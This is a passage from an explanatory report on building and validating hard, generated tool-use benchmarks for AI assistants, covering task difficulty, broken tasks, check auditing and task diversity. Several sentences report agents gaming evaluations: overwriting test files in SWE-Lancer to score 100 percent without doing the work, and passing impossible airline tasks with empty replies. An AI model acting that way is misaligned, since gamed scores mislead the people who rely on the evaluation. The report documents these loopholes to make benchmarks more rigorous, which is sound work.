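Dsouza and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.1 invent the list of settings. It added several that concern the user, such as how cooperative the customer is, whether preferences are stated or implied, and when details emerge. With this list, BeTaL could get within 1 or 2 points of the two harder goals. But it missed the two easier goals by up to 24 points, compared with up to 16 for the settings that people had designed. To cover the full range of difficulty, a template needs settings that can make tasks easy as well as hard.

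BeTaL also controls only the average success rate. A set with a 50 percent success rate could contain tasks that the target model solves half the time, or an equal mix of tasks it always solves and tasks it never solves. These sets would have the same pass^1 but very different consistency scores.

### Starting from failures

A generator can also find where models fail and write more tasks that target those failures. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Failure to Mastery* with HardGen, a pipeline that makes training data. They first tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 2,095 tools. Both models failed on 1,204 of them. HardGen arranges these tools in a graph and builds chains of calls that lead to a chosen tool, running each call to confirm that it works.

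A model writing a request directly from such a chain would tend to list the steps, so HardGen has one model summarize the chain as a single imaginary tool and another write a request for that tool. In Priya's case, searching her email, listing her payments and sending the balance might become a tool called `settle_account`, and the request might be "Square things up with Tomas for the lighting." The assistant gets only the original tools and has to work out the steps.

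Another model then attempts the request with a description of the imaginary tool as a hint, and receives corrections after wrong calls. HardGen keeps only the examples in which this model gets every call right within three tries. The final set has 27,000 examples, with an average of 3.2 calls each.

Training on the hard requests raised scores on the multi-turn part of a public function-calling test. Qwen3-4B scored 63.1 percent with them in its training data and 54.4 percent without them, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 40.1 and 32.2 percent. It's less clear that the imaginary tools made the requests much harder. Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 400 pairs of requests, one written with an imaginary tool and one without. GPT-4o judged the request written with the tool harder in 69 percent of pairs when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote them, but in only 56 percent when Qwen3-30B,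 the model that produced the actual training set, wrote them.

Failures by two small models are a reasonable basis for training small models, but they reveal little about what is hard for a leading assistant. A team building a test this way would need the failures of much stronger models, and would have to rule out failures caused by broken tools. *EvoBench* (2026), a test for models of rivers and other environmental systems, has a safeguard that could be adapted. It treats a failure as a real weakness only if several models share it and a conventional simulation succeeds. If the simulation also fails, *EvoBench* treats the data as the probable cause.

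### Hard for which model?

A success rate depends on the model, so "50 percent difficulty" is meaningless without naming one. This matters most when that model is also being compared.

Suppose two assistants, A and B, each solve 70 of 100 tasks. Both solve the same 55, each solves another 15 that the other fails, and both fail the last 15. If a team keeps only the 30 tasks that A failed, A scores 0 percent and B scores 50 percent, though they are equally good. If it keeps the 45 tasks that at least one of them failed, both score 33 percent. The second rule is fair to A and B, but it could still be unfair to a third assistant with different strengths.

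Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 models in turn to filter easy questions out of language understanding tests, then ranked all the models on the questions that remained. Stronger filtering models left harder questions. On one test, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering, and none scored above 45 percent after filtering with the strongest model. But the rankings changed with the choice of filtering model, and that model's own rank usually fell by several places and never rose. Filtering also left a higher proportion of questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison depended more on the questions with the least certain answers.

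A filter that removes fewer questions can bias model rankings less. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. To check for bias, they repeated the selection without one of the models and then tested that model on the resulting questions. The only change in the ranking was that two models less than a point apart swapped places. This filter removed about a third of the questions, while the one that Phang and colleagues used often removed more than half in its first pass.

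The difficulty didn't last. The seven models scored between 47 and 75 percent on the selected questions. Within six weeks, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had scored above that range, and the best had reached 91.6 percent. These are factual questions, not tool-use tasks, but tests tuned to a group of current models will generally have the same problem.

A team can rerun BeTaL with a newer target model, which restores the difficulty but changes what the scores mean. An assistant that solves half of this year's tasks may be much better than one that solved half of last year's. To measure progress, the team would also have to run new models on the old task sets.

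Measured difficulty also depends on which other models take part. On the older airline tasks, with Gemini-3-Flash playing the user, Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied for first as assistants. On the tasks from Keren and colleagues, Claude stayed first and Gemini-3-Flash fell to fourth, 15 points behind GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2 playing the user, Gemini-3-Flash beat GPT-5.2 by 22 points. There are only 50 airline tasks, so these scores are noisy, but the reversal is large. Gemini models had also written, checked and rewritten the tasks. A team that reports a difficulty level should therefore name the simulated user and the generator as well as the assistant.

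Keren and colleagues hardened AppWorld tasks against Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose scores then fell by 34 and 30 points. The scores of two DeepSeek models not used in the hardening fell by 24 and 30 points. Most of the added difficulty therefore carried over to other models, but one run on 50 tasks is too little data to rule out a moderate bias against the two target models.

### When users become too difficult

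Keren and colleagues justify their rewriting by saying that real requests are ambiguous, change over time and are sometimes adversarial. Each of Alice Vance's tricks is plausible on its own, since people do forget order numbers, pick the wrong order and ask for discounts. But Alice does all of this in one conversation, and she also claims a special status and exaggerates the balance on her gift card. The prompt for the rewriting model requires a trick for every change to the records, so a customer with more errands will also be more deceitful, and there's no reason to expect that of real customers.

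The telecom customer Ido Levy is more believable, because an honest person could easily behave as he does. He reports that his phone has no service, doesn't give his number until the assistant asks for it, and wrongly says that he paid an overdue bill last week. When the assistant shows him the records, he accepts the correction.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they used prompts to produce ambiguous, changing and infeasible requests, without studying records of human conversations. Their method can show that an assistant handles vague requests badly, but a team needs data on real users to learn how often the assistant will receive them. Without such data, a low score on adversarial tasks is best read as a stress-test result, and it should appear beside the score on the base tasks.

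TASTE keeps its tasks solvable by never changing the correct arguments during rewriting. As a result, whenever the user and the database disagree, the database is right and the user eventually gives in. This is unrealistic, because a real shop's records are sometimes wrong, and a customer who insists that she has already paid may be telling the truth. It also means that an assistant could do well by distrusting every customer and repeating its refusals. A more balanced test would include some customers who are right when the database is wrong, with evidence elsewhere in the records that the assistant could find if it took their claims seriously.

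## How can one tell a hard task from a broken one?

When every assistant fails a task, the task may be very hard or impossible to pass, and the scores look the same either way. A team that makes tasks difficult on purpose therefore needs several kinds of separate evidence that the tasks work, because tasks break in different ways.

### How tasks break

Priya Raman's request to pay Tomas Novak for the lighting and book a call with him could break in any of these ways:

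| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The corrected invoice leaves out "before the deposit" | A careful assistant may pay £430 and fail |
| Contradictory records | The calendar puts the insurer's call at 14:00, and the insurer's email puts it at 15:00 | The assistant can't tell which hour is free |
| Reference solution breaks a rule | The solution books 9:00, although Priya takes no calls before 10:00 | An assistant that respects her settings fails |
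| Several right answers, one accepted | Priya has no call with the insurer, so 14:00 and 15:00 both suit, but the check accepts only 15:00 | An assistant that picks 14:00 fails |
| Check passes wrong work | The check looks for a payment to Novak but ignores the amount | An assistant that pays £430 passes |

The first four faults lower scores, so a team can mistake them for difficulty. The last fault raises scores. A wrong reference solution can lower or raise them, since it also rewards assistants that break the rule, perhaps including the model that wrote the solution.

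People make these mistakes too. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every airline and shop task in τ-bench by hand. In one airline task, the reference solution gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and he wants to do neither. The reference solution to a shop task exchanges an item for an identical one, which the policy also forbids. In another airline task, the customer wants the second-cheapest flight and two itineraries qualify, but the test accepts only one. Some customers ask to pay with "the credit card" when they have two on file.

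An assistant can also pass many of the original airline tasks without doing anything. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 38 percent of them ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an assistant that returns empty replies passes all of these tasks and scores 38 percent, more than the 35 percent scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. *Trajectory2Task* avoids this problem by requiring certain lookups before it counts a refusal as correct.

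### Why failures concentrate broken tasks

Suppose that 95 of 100 tasks are valid, and that a model solves 90 percent of the valid tasks and none of the broken ones. On average it fails 9.5 valid tasks and 5 broken ones, so broken tasks make up 5 of its 14.5 failures, or about a third. In general, if a share *b* of the tasks is broken and the model solves a share *s* of the valid ones, the broken share of its failures is

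$$\frac{b}{b + (1-b)(1-s)}.$$

If 5 percent of tasks are broken, and a model solves 98 percent of the valid tasks but none of the broken ones, then 72 percent of the tasks it fails are broken. A team that keeps only the tasks its best model fails can therefore turn a fairly clean set into a mostly broken one.

Keeping only the tasks that several models fail can further raise the share of broken ones. If three models each solved 90 percent of the valid tasks and their failures were independent, all three would fail only about 0.1 of the 95 valid tasks on average, and almost every task left would be broken. Real models tend to fail the same tasks, so the effect is weaker. Filtering also tends to remove tasks with lenient checks, because models rarely fail those.

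The calculation assumes that nobody ever passes a broken task, but an assistant can pass one by luck, for example when a customer has two credit cards and the check accepts only one. If the odds are even, the task looks moderately hard on a single attempt, but a faultless assistant would score only about 6 percent under pass^4.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an audit of recorded failures from five tests in which agents operate a computer or browser. Of the audited failures, 15.3 percent were wrongly recorded as failures (95 percent confidence interval, 10.4 to 22.0). In most of these cases the agent had done the task and the check rejected its work, and in the rest the task itself was broken. On WebArena, 21.7 percent of failures were acceptable behavior that the answer matching rejected, while on AssistantBench the same share came from broken tasks, such as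 those caused by dead search engines.

### Rules and replay

Keren and colleagues run six checks on each task they generate, roughly from least to most resource-intensive, and stop at the first failure. A model then tries to repair the task using the error message. If repairs and fresh attempts keep failing, the pipeline moves on to another tool sequence.

The first three checks are rules in code. Every argument must have a value, every customer or order in the solution must exist in the starting records, and the records must fit the database's format. These rules take almost no compute to run. They would catch a payment to someone who isn't among Priya's saved payees, but not a payment of the wrong amount.

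The fourth check runs the reference solution. It catches calls that the software rejects, such as cancelling an order that has already shipped. But software usually enforces only part of a policy. The $150 certificate would probably have passed, because the tool could issue it whether or not the customer had changed his flight.

Dong and colleagues require a replay for each ToolSpace task, which shows that the solution and the check agree. But a language model wrote both the request and the check from the same chain of calls. If it misunderstood the chain, both could contain the misunderstanding, and the replay would still succeed.

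Replay can also miss a faulty tool. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of tool-using test environments, describes a tool defect that could never change a verdict, because the reference solution and the assistant's run used the same tool.

### Testing the check

A successful replay shows that the check accepts one right answer. To find out whether it rejects wrong answers, a team has to supply some. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which generates training tasks for computer-use agents, runs each check *e* on the starting state $s_0$, a correct final state $s^+$ and several deliberately wrong states $s_k^-$. It requires

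$$e(s_0) = 0, \qquad e(s^+) = 1, \qquad e(s_k^-) < 1 \ \text{ for every } k.$$

If the check fails this test, a model rewrites it, and the program tests the rewrite on newly generated states. After two failed repairs, the pipeline discards the task.

For Priya's request, the team can take the wrong states from the mistakes her records make likely, such as a payment of £430 or a call at 9:00. The team should also try a second correct state, such as the right event under a different title, because a check that rejects every mistake may also reject correct results.

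*DocOps* (2026), a test of document editing, measured how reliable its checks were by introducing five kinds of error into the results of 36 tasks. The checks caught 174 of the 180 errors. People also reviewed 128 verdicts and disagreed with six, three of them wrong passes and three wrong failures.

Other tests have much weaker checks. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official checks of six benchmarks by running candidate answers through them. In Agents' Last Exam, the checks for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. In DeepSWE, a programming test, the checks for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference fix with one piece removed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 did better, with checks for 6 of 66 tasks accepting a corrupted output. Across the benchmarks, checks were too lenient more often than too strict.

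*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found one cause of leniency in checks that its own pipeline extracted for computer-use tasks. Of 135 checks, 76 compared the results only with values computed during the same run. For Priya, an equivalent check would test whether the payment matches the balance the assistant worked out, so an assistant that wrongly worked out £430 and then paid £430 would pass. The team fixed this by inserting the intermediate values from the reference solution.

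### Review by a model

In Keren and colleagues' fifth check, a language model reviews the task, the policy and the records for fatal faults. It can catch violations that the software permits, such as the certificate. It can also detect when a customer's brief tells her to say she has a business-class ticket but the records show basic economy, and the solution depends on which is true.

The review prompt tells the model to reject a task only if no competent assistant could complete it. The faults it lists include forbidden actions, impossible records, contradictions and missing steps, but not requests with two acceptable outcomes. The reviewing model may therefore pass a task in which the customer has two credit cards and doesn't say which to use. Keren and colleagues also used the same model, Gemini-3-Flash, to write the base tasks and review them, so it could misread the policy the same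 way both times.

A reviewing model can better judge whether a task is broken if it has evidence from real runs. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), one agent collects a task's specification, records of past attempts and complaints posted online. A second agent uses this material to judge whether the task is solvable and correctly scored, and a third verifies the report. Past attempts can reveal a correct solution that the task's writer didn't think of. A newly generated task has no such history, so its team would have to run some assistants on it first.

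### A trial run with hints

In the sixth check, Keren and colleagues have an agent attempt the task, because reading it can't establish whether the assistant can get every fact it needs by talking to the simulated user. An agent with no hints might fail a valid task because it is hard, while an agent with the full solution could copy it without talking to the user. They therefore give the agent the reference calls in shuffled order with some arguments hidden. The task passes if the agent reaches the correct final state.

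In the reported runs, the program hid 30 percent of each call's arguments, rounded up, so a call with three arguments lost one. For Priya's request, the agent might see `send_payment` with Novak and the business account filled in and the amount hidden. It would then have to find the £280 itself, and if the invoice were ambiguous, it would probably fail and expose the fault. But if the program hid the account instead, the agent would see the £280 in the hint and could succeed despite the ambiguity. If the program chose the hidden argument at random, the fault would go unnoticed two times in three.

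Keren and colleagues tested the method on the older, human-written tasks. They labeled a task invalid if Cuadron and colleagues had changed an action in its solution or substantially rewritten its request, and valid if it was unchanged. They left out tasks with minor corrections.

| | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 86 |
| Invalid tasks | 8 | 9 |
| Precision (share of passed tasks that are valid) | 1.0 | 0.97 |
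| Recall (share of valid tasks that pass) | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Keren and colleagues conclude that a task that passes is almost certainly valid. That depends on how many valid tasks go in. The shop set was already 90 percent valid, so a verifier that passed everything would have had a precision of 0.90. The reported figures imply that about 64 of the 77 valid shop tasks passed, along with about 2 of the 9 invalid ones. The verifier therefore missed about 22 percent of the faults. If *v* is the share of valid tasks in the input, precision is

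$$\frac{0.83\,v}{0.83\,v + 0.22\,(1-v)}.$$

| Valid share of the input | Precision |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 30% | 62% |

The first five checks should raise the share of valid tasks among those that reach the verifier, but the size of the increase is unknown. The verifier's error rate is also very uncertain. It caught all eight invalid airline tasks, but a verifier that misses 22 percent of faults would still catch all eight about one time in seven. All 17 invalid tasks contain mistakes that people made, and a language model may make different ones.

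The verifier rejected about a quarter of the valid airline tasks and a sixth of the valid shop tasks. It probably rejects hard tasks more often than easy ones, since it has to solve each task, though with hints. Gemini-3-Flash also served as the verifier, so the finished test may lack valid tasks that Gemini-3-Flash can't solve even with hints. *HERA* (2026) uses a stricter check, in which a separate agent must complete the task without hints. This gives better evidence that the task is solvable, but limits difficulty even more.

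After testing 11 pairs of assistant and simulated user, Keren and colleagues manually examined the 15 tasks that no pair had solved (one airline, seven shop and seven telecom). They judged all 15 valid and attributed the failures to the assistants. This is stronger evidence than the verifier's precision, because any impossible tasks should be in this group. If 5 percent of the 278 tasks had been impossible, the group would have contained about 14 of them.

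The hand check is limited because the researchers were judging their own tasks, and because tasks with two acceptable answers would seldom have been in the group they checked. If each pair had an even chance of picking the accepted answer, all 11 would fail such a task only once in 2,048 times, even with a single attempt each. To find those tasks, someone would have to read the ones that some assistants passed and others failed.

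### Human review

Dong and colleagues had three experts with doctoral-level training review every candidate task and its checking script for their harder versions of AutomationBench and the banking test. The experts worked independently, and a task needed at least two approvals. They agreed 93.1 percent of the time, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.82. This statistic corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

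The two reported figures give a chance agreement of about 62 percent. If the only verdicts were approve and reject, and most were approvals, this implies that about a quarter were rejections. The candidates had apparently already passed the replay check, so the experts seem to have found many faults that replay missed.

Experts who agree closely could still all overlook the same fault. Their review also took only two days and covered at least the 398 tasks that were kept. With eight-hour days, each expert had less than two and a half minutes per task. That is enough time to spot an unclear request or an obviously incomplete script, but hardly enough to work through a long solution, and the models averaged more than 56 tool calls on the AutomationBench tasks.

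In *I-PTC* (2026), which tests tool-using agents on human-written tasks, two authors reviewed every task for hidden assumptions, such as an unstated time zone or tie-breaking rule, and edited it until they agreed. They then ran strong models on the tasks to find faulty checks and tasks that were impossible or trivially easy.

Reading a random sample of tasks, as Shepard and Salimans did for AutomationBench, takes less work but can't rule out a sizable share of faulty tasks. If 30 random tasks contain no faults, up to about 10 percent of the whole set could still be faulty, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking at outliers from pilot runs. An easy task that every agent fails may be impossible, and a hard task that weak agents pass may have a shortcut.

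### How sound are human-written tests?

Tasks written by people can be broken too. Zhu and colleagues audited ten widely used agent benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could complete without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it, and seven had checks that could misjudge whether the agent had succeeded. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, agents could overwrite the test files and score 100 percent without doing any of the work. In OSWorld, 13 of 46 browser tasks had stopped working because websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points. Generated tasks that include their own records and tools avoid the problem of changing websites.

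The corrections to τ-bench show how much broken tasks can distort a comparison. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors had capped scores at roughly 70 percent for the airline and 92 percent for the shop. They also judged that 31 of the 50 airline requests and 53 of the 115 shop requests lacked necessary detail. They tested three models before and after the corrections, averaging three runs:

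| Model | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% → 78.9% | 77.1% → 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% → 72.1% | 73.3% → 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.3% → 58.5% | 64.3% → 66.9% |

GPT-5 ranked last on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones, where it led Qwen3 by 20 points. About three fifths of its failures disappeared. Some of those failures may have been on valid tasks that became easier when the team added detail to the requests.

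It is still unclear how many of the 50 airline tasks were broken. Cuadron and colleagues list 24 corrected solutions, but a ceiling of 70 percent implies that only about 15 tasks were impossible. Keren and colleagues, using the τ²-Bench edition and their own definition, counted eight. Part of the difference is that some corrections, such as removing an unnecessary flight search from the reference solution, hardly affect a final-state check. If some of the tasks that Keren and colleagues labeled valid were faulty, their verifier's true precision was below 1.0.

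Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks takes the strictest view, listing 24 of the 50 as having known problems. The project uses only the other 26 for its main results. Excluding tasks avoids arguments about how to repair them. But with 26 tasks and a score of around 50 percent, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish similar assistants.

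Repairs can also be wrong. In one airline task, a customer named Raj Sanchez wants to cancel a booking and says that a representative approved this over the phone. The original solution looks up the booking and leaves it unchanged. Cuadron and colleagues changed the solution so that the assistant cancels the booking. Keren and colleagues use what appears to be the same case as an example in their prompt for writing difficult users. In their version, the ticket is basic economy without insurance, and the assistant should refuse.

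## How varied are the tasks that models write?

Five hundred valid tasks still make a poor test if most of them repeat the same request with different names. People also write repetitive tasks, as in the older airline tasks, but a model can produce thousands of near-copies, and their new names and details make the repetition hard to notice.

### Why models repeat themselves

A model given the same prompt repeatedly tends to reuse the same names and scenarios. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests. Each model repeated itself, and different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes with long passages in common.

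Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the evidence that models give similar answers is weaker than it looks. The original work compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be less alike. Much of the reported similarity came from answering the same request, though some remained after correcting for this. The correction matters less for task generation than for the debate about creativity, because a task generator usually answers the same request repeatedly.

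One cause of repetition is post-training, which turns a model that continues text into a helpful assistant. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through post-training. They had 13 versions of it answer each prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, averaged over 15 kinds of task. One line of models first imitated reasoning examples written by two other models, and lost 62 percent of the original variety in that step. A second line learned from a wider range of sources. Its variety was 38 percent below the original after the same step, and fell by another 23 percent of the original when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Both lines finished with little more than a third of the original variety. Models that skipped these steps and went straight to reinforcement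 learning kept 93 percent. The comparison of sources isn't clean, because the second line started from the first line's already narrowed model.

In stories written by the first line of models, a measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after post-training, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A task generator with the same tendency would write requests that are worded differently but describe the same task. Going back to the original model would lower quality, since a judging model preferred the post-trained models' stories in more than 97 percent of comparisons.

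*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the narrowing to the people who compare answers for preference training. They systematically favor familiar text, so the model learns to favor it too. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) found that the markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's also make answers more alike, even when the program samples words more randomly. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can also be more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and dataset.

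The generator's prompt can make the tasks even less varied. If every prompt has the same layout, the same few seed examples and the same required fields, the tasks will tend to have the same structure.

### What repetition does to a score

Suppose that a test has *n* tasks in families of *m* similar tasks, and that *ρ* is the correlation between an assistant's results on two tasks from the same family. If passing one task makes passing the other no more likely, *ρ* is 0. If the assistant always passes or fails both, *ρ* is 1. The test then carries about as much information as

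$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this standard correction to safety tests whose prompts come from shared templates.

Take a test of 500 tasks in 50 families of ten, on which an assistant scores 70 percent:

| Correlation within families | Equivalent independent tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
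| 0 | 500 | 2.0 points |
| 0.2 | 179 | 3.4 points |
| 0.5 | 91 | 4.8 points |
| 1 | 50 | 6.5 points |

A team that ignores the families would report 70 percent plus or minus 4 points. With a correlation of 0.5 within families, the correct margin is more than 9 points. Writing ten times as many tasks from the same families would raise the equivalent number of independent tasks only from 91 to 99. If all 500 tasks were near-copies of one task, with a correlation of 0.9, they would be equivalent to 1.1 independent tasks.

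*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation within each group from the results and widen the error bars to match. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, accounts for the same correlation by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random instead of single tasks. Small tests need more care, since only one of the methods that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) considers for grouped questions, a Bayesian model that includes the groups, gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

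All these corrections require knowing which tasks belong together. In a reading test, the questions about one passage obviously do. Generated tasks have no such obvious grouping, so the team has to decide what makes two tasks alike.

Repetition can also distort the score, and wider error bars don't correct this. If a generator writes 200 of 500 tasks about refunds, refund tasks make up 40 percent of the score, no matter how often real customers ask for refunds.

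### Wording, scenario and tool use

Priya Raman's request was "Pay Tomas what I still owe him for the lighting, and send him an invite for the call he wants on Thursday." A generator could vary it in three ways:

| What changes | New task |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Could you square up with Tomas for the lights and get Thursday's call with him into the diary?" |
| Scenario | A caterer wants to pay her florist the rest of his bill and invite him to a tasting |
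| Tool use | "Pay Tomas what I still owe him for the lighting, and tell him I can't make the call he wants on Thursday." |

The caterer's task has a new person, new records and new sums, but the assistant can solve it with the same five tools in the same order. The request to tell Tomas that Priya can't make the call requires an email instead of a calendar entry. A measure based on words would rate this request as closest to the original, although it is the only one of the three that needs a different tool.

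A team has to choose a measure of variety that fits what it wants to test. Tasks need varied wording to test whether assistants understand unusual phrasing, and varied tool use to test planning. Varied scenarios also matter because many of the traps are in the records.

### Four measures

**Nearest-neighbor similarity** is the similarity between a task and the most similar other task in the set. It detects copies that barely raise the average similarity over all pairs. In a set of 1,000 tasks made of 500 identical pairs on unrelated subjects, every task has a nearest-neighbor similarity of 1, but the average over all pairs is about 0.001 because each task resembles only one of the 999 others.

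The other three measures work on tool sequences. Here are three short ones, using tools from τ-bench's airline:

| Task | Gold tool sequence |
|---|---|
| 1 | `get_user_details`, `search_direct_flight`, `book_reservation` |
| 2 | `get_user_details`, `search_onestop_flight`, `book_reservation` |
| 3 | `get_user_details`, `search_direct_flight`, `update_reservation_flights` |

The **type-token ratio** is the number of different runs of calls divided by the total number of runs. Each of these sequences contains two runs of two calls, which makes six runs in total. Tasks 1 and 3 begin with the same run, so five of the six are different, and the ratio is 5/6, or 0.83. Keren and colleagues average the ratio over runs of two to six calls.

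The **weighted edit distance** is the lowest total weight of the edits that turn one sequence of tool calls into another. Adding or removing a call has a weight of 1. Replacing a call has a weight of 0.33 if both tools do a similar job, such as two kinds of flight search. The weight is 0.66 if the jobs differ but both tools only read records or both change them, and 1 if one only reads records and the other changes them.

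| Pair | Replacements | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Direct search for one-stop search | 0.33 |
| 1 and 3 | Booking for changing flights | 0.66 |
| 2 and 3 | Both of these | 0.99 |

The average is 0.66. If every replacement counted as 1, tasks 1 and 2 would be as far apart as tasks 1 and 3, even though tasks 1 and 2 are nearly the same.

**Tool-frequency entropy** measures how evenly a set uses the available tools. If a share $p_t$ of all calls goes to tool *t*, the entropy is

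$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

which Keren and colleagues divide by its largest possible value, the base-2 logarithm of the number of tools. The example has nine calls: three to one tool, two each to two others, and one each to another two. That gives 2.20, and with the airline's 14 tools the largest value is 3.81, so the normalized entropy is 0.58. A set that used all 14 tools equally often would score 1, in whatever order it used them.

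### Near-twins in a large training set

Jeong and Yoon audited the 43,300 training tasks they had generated. They compared the tasks by word counts, giving rare words more weight, on a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). The average similarity between two tasks was only 0.13, but the median similarity between a task and its closest match was 0.83. For 8.3 percent of the tasks, or about 3,600, similarity to the closest match was above 0.99.

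Jeong and Yoon attribute most of the repetition to templates shared across companies, not to the practice of writing ten tasks for each simulated company. They calculate that if that practice were the cause, about 78 percent of the near-twin pairs would come from the same company, but only 17 percent did. A team that used such tasks as a test and grouped them by company to compute error bars would therefore fail to account for most of these pairs.

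Jeong and Yoon sorted the texts into nine clusters by wording. The clusters looked distinct on a map, but the tasks did not really differ from one cluster to another. In every cluster, customer records were the main subject of 53 to 61 percent of the tasks, and the user was an account manager in 53 to 63 percent. When they compared the sets of tools available in each task, the same tasks separated clearly into groups such as customer records, billing, project management and support.

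They conclude that the tasks vary mainly in their tools. This is partly because of how they built the companies. Every company has the same ten tools for staff records, email and chat, plus four (search, list, get and update) for each further type of record, so each has 10, 14, 18, 22 or 26 tools. Searching for an invoice and searching for a support ticket count as different tools, though an assistant does much the same thing with both. The audit also compared the tools available in each task, not the tools its solution needs, so it can't show how many different plans the tasks require. On the other hand, two tasks with nearly identical texts may start from different records and have different answers, so the 8.3 percent may overstate the repetition.

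### A smaller test with fewer twins

Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, found far less repetition in a test of how AI agents work in teams. They audited 861 tasks drafted by Gemini 3 Flash. The tasks fall into 45 groups by field, complexity and the pattern in which the agents pass messages. The researchers compared only tasks in the same group, 8,791 pairs in all. The median similarity was 0.16 by word overlap, using the measure from Self-Instruct's filter, and one pair exceeded 0.90. The median similarity in meaning was 0.44, and three pairs exceeded 0.90. The researchers read these pairs and judged that the tasks in each pair tested different behavior.

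The two audits are hard to compare. Mazumder and colleagues examined 2.4 percent of the 370,230 possible pairs among the 861 tasks. These pairs were the most likely to be similar, but the team would have missed a template shared across groups. Jeong and Yoon would likewise have missed most of the twins they found if they had compared only tasks from the same company. Set size also affects the comparison, because each task in a set 50 times as large has 50 times as many chances to have a twin.

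The generation method probably also helped keep the tasks varied. The program always prompted the model for a task in whichever group had the fewest, so the model couldn't keep writing the same kind. Two people then independently reviewed every task. About 10 percent needed corrections, mostly for mistakes such as missing fields rather than for repetition.

### Choosing sequences that differ

Keren and colleagues reduce repetition before any text is written. Their sampler, described earlier, produces a pool of 2,000 distinct tool sequences. The K-medoids algorithm then divides the pool into as many clusters as the team wants tasks. Each cluster has a medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others, and the algorithm tries to make these totals as small as possible. Only the medoids become tasks, so 60 variations on canceling a booking and asking for a refund would probably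 produce only one or two tasks.

In the airline examples that Keren and colleagues show, clusters built with the weighted edit distance each kept to a single purpose, such as demanding a refund, while those built with the plain distance mixed unrelated tasks. If the judging model rejects a medoid as implausible, the next closest member of the cluster replaces it. If the model rejects the whole cluster, the program removes those sequences and clusters the rest again, keeping the medoids already accepted.

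The table compares the older, human-written tasks with the generated ones.

| Measure | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sequences | 30 → 50 of 50 | 75 → 114 of 114 | 94 → 114 of 114 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.37 → 0.78 | 0.39 → 0.65 | 0.38 → 0.71 |
| Weighted edit distance | 3.76 → 8.42 | 4.89 → 7.07 | 4.32 → 5.50 |
| Tool-frequency entropy | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.80 |
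| Average number of calls | 2.8 → 11.4 | 4.8 → 10.7 | 4.5 → 6.5 |

Every measure rose in every domain, but some of the gains mean less than others. The method guarantees distinct sequences because the pool contains no duplicates. Edit distance grows with the number of calls because longer sequences have more to change. Edit distance divided by the average number of calls fell in all three domains (from 1.32 to 0.74 in the airline domain). This correction is crude, but it shows that length alone could account for the increase in edit distance.

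The type-token ratio is better evidence of variety. It nearly doubled, even though longer sequences tend to lower it by giving a generator more chances to repeat itself. Most of the gain is in runs of three or more calls. For runs of two, the shop's ratio fell from 0.15 to 0.12.

Keren and colleagues also repeated the comparison using the shortest successful runs instead of the reference solutions. The type-token ratios were again much higher for the generated tasks. But the generated telecom tasks now had slightly fewer distinct sequences than the older ones (102 compared with 107), so some tasks with different reference solutions could be solved in the same way.

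### Would a strong model do as well on its own?

Keren and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna the airline's policy, its tool definitions and the existing gold sequences, and asked it to write 100 new ones. They compared these with 100 sequences of the same lengths from their sampler.

| Measure | GPT-6 Luna | TASTE's sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct sequences | 56 | 68 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.49 | 0.84 |
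| Weighted edit distance | 3.34 | 3.51 |
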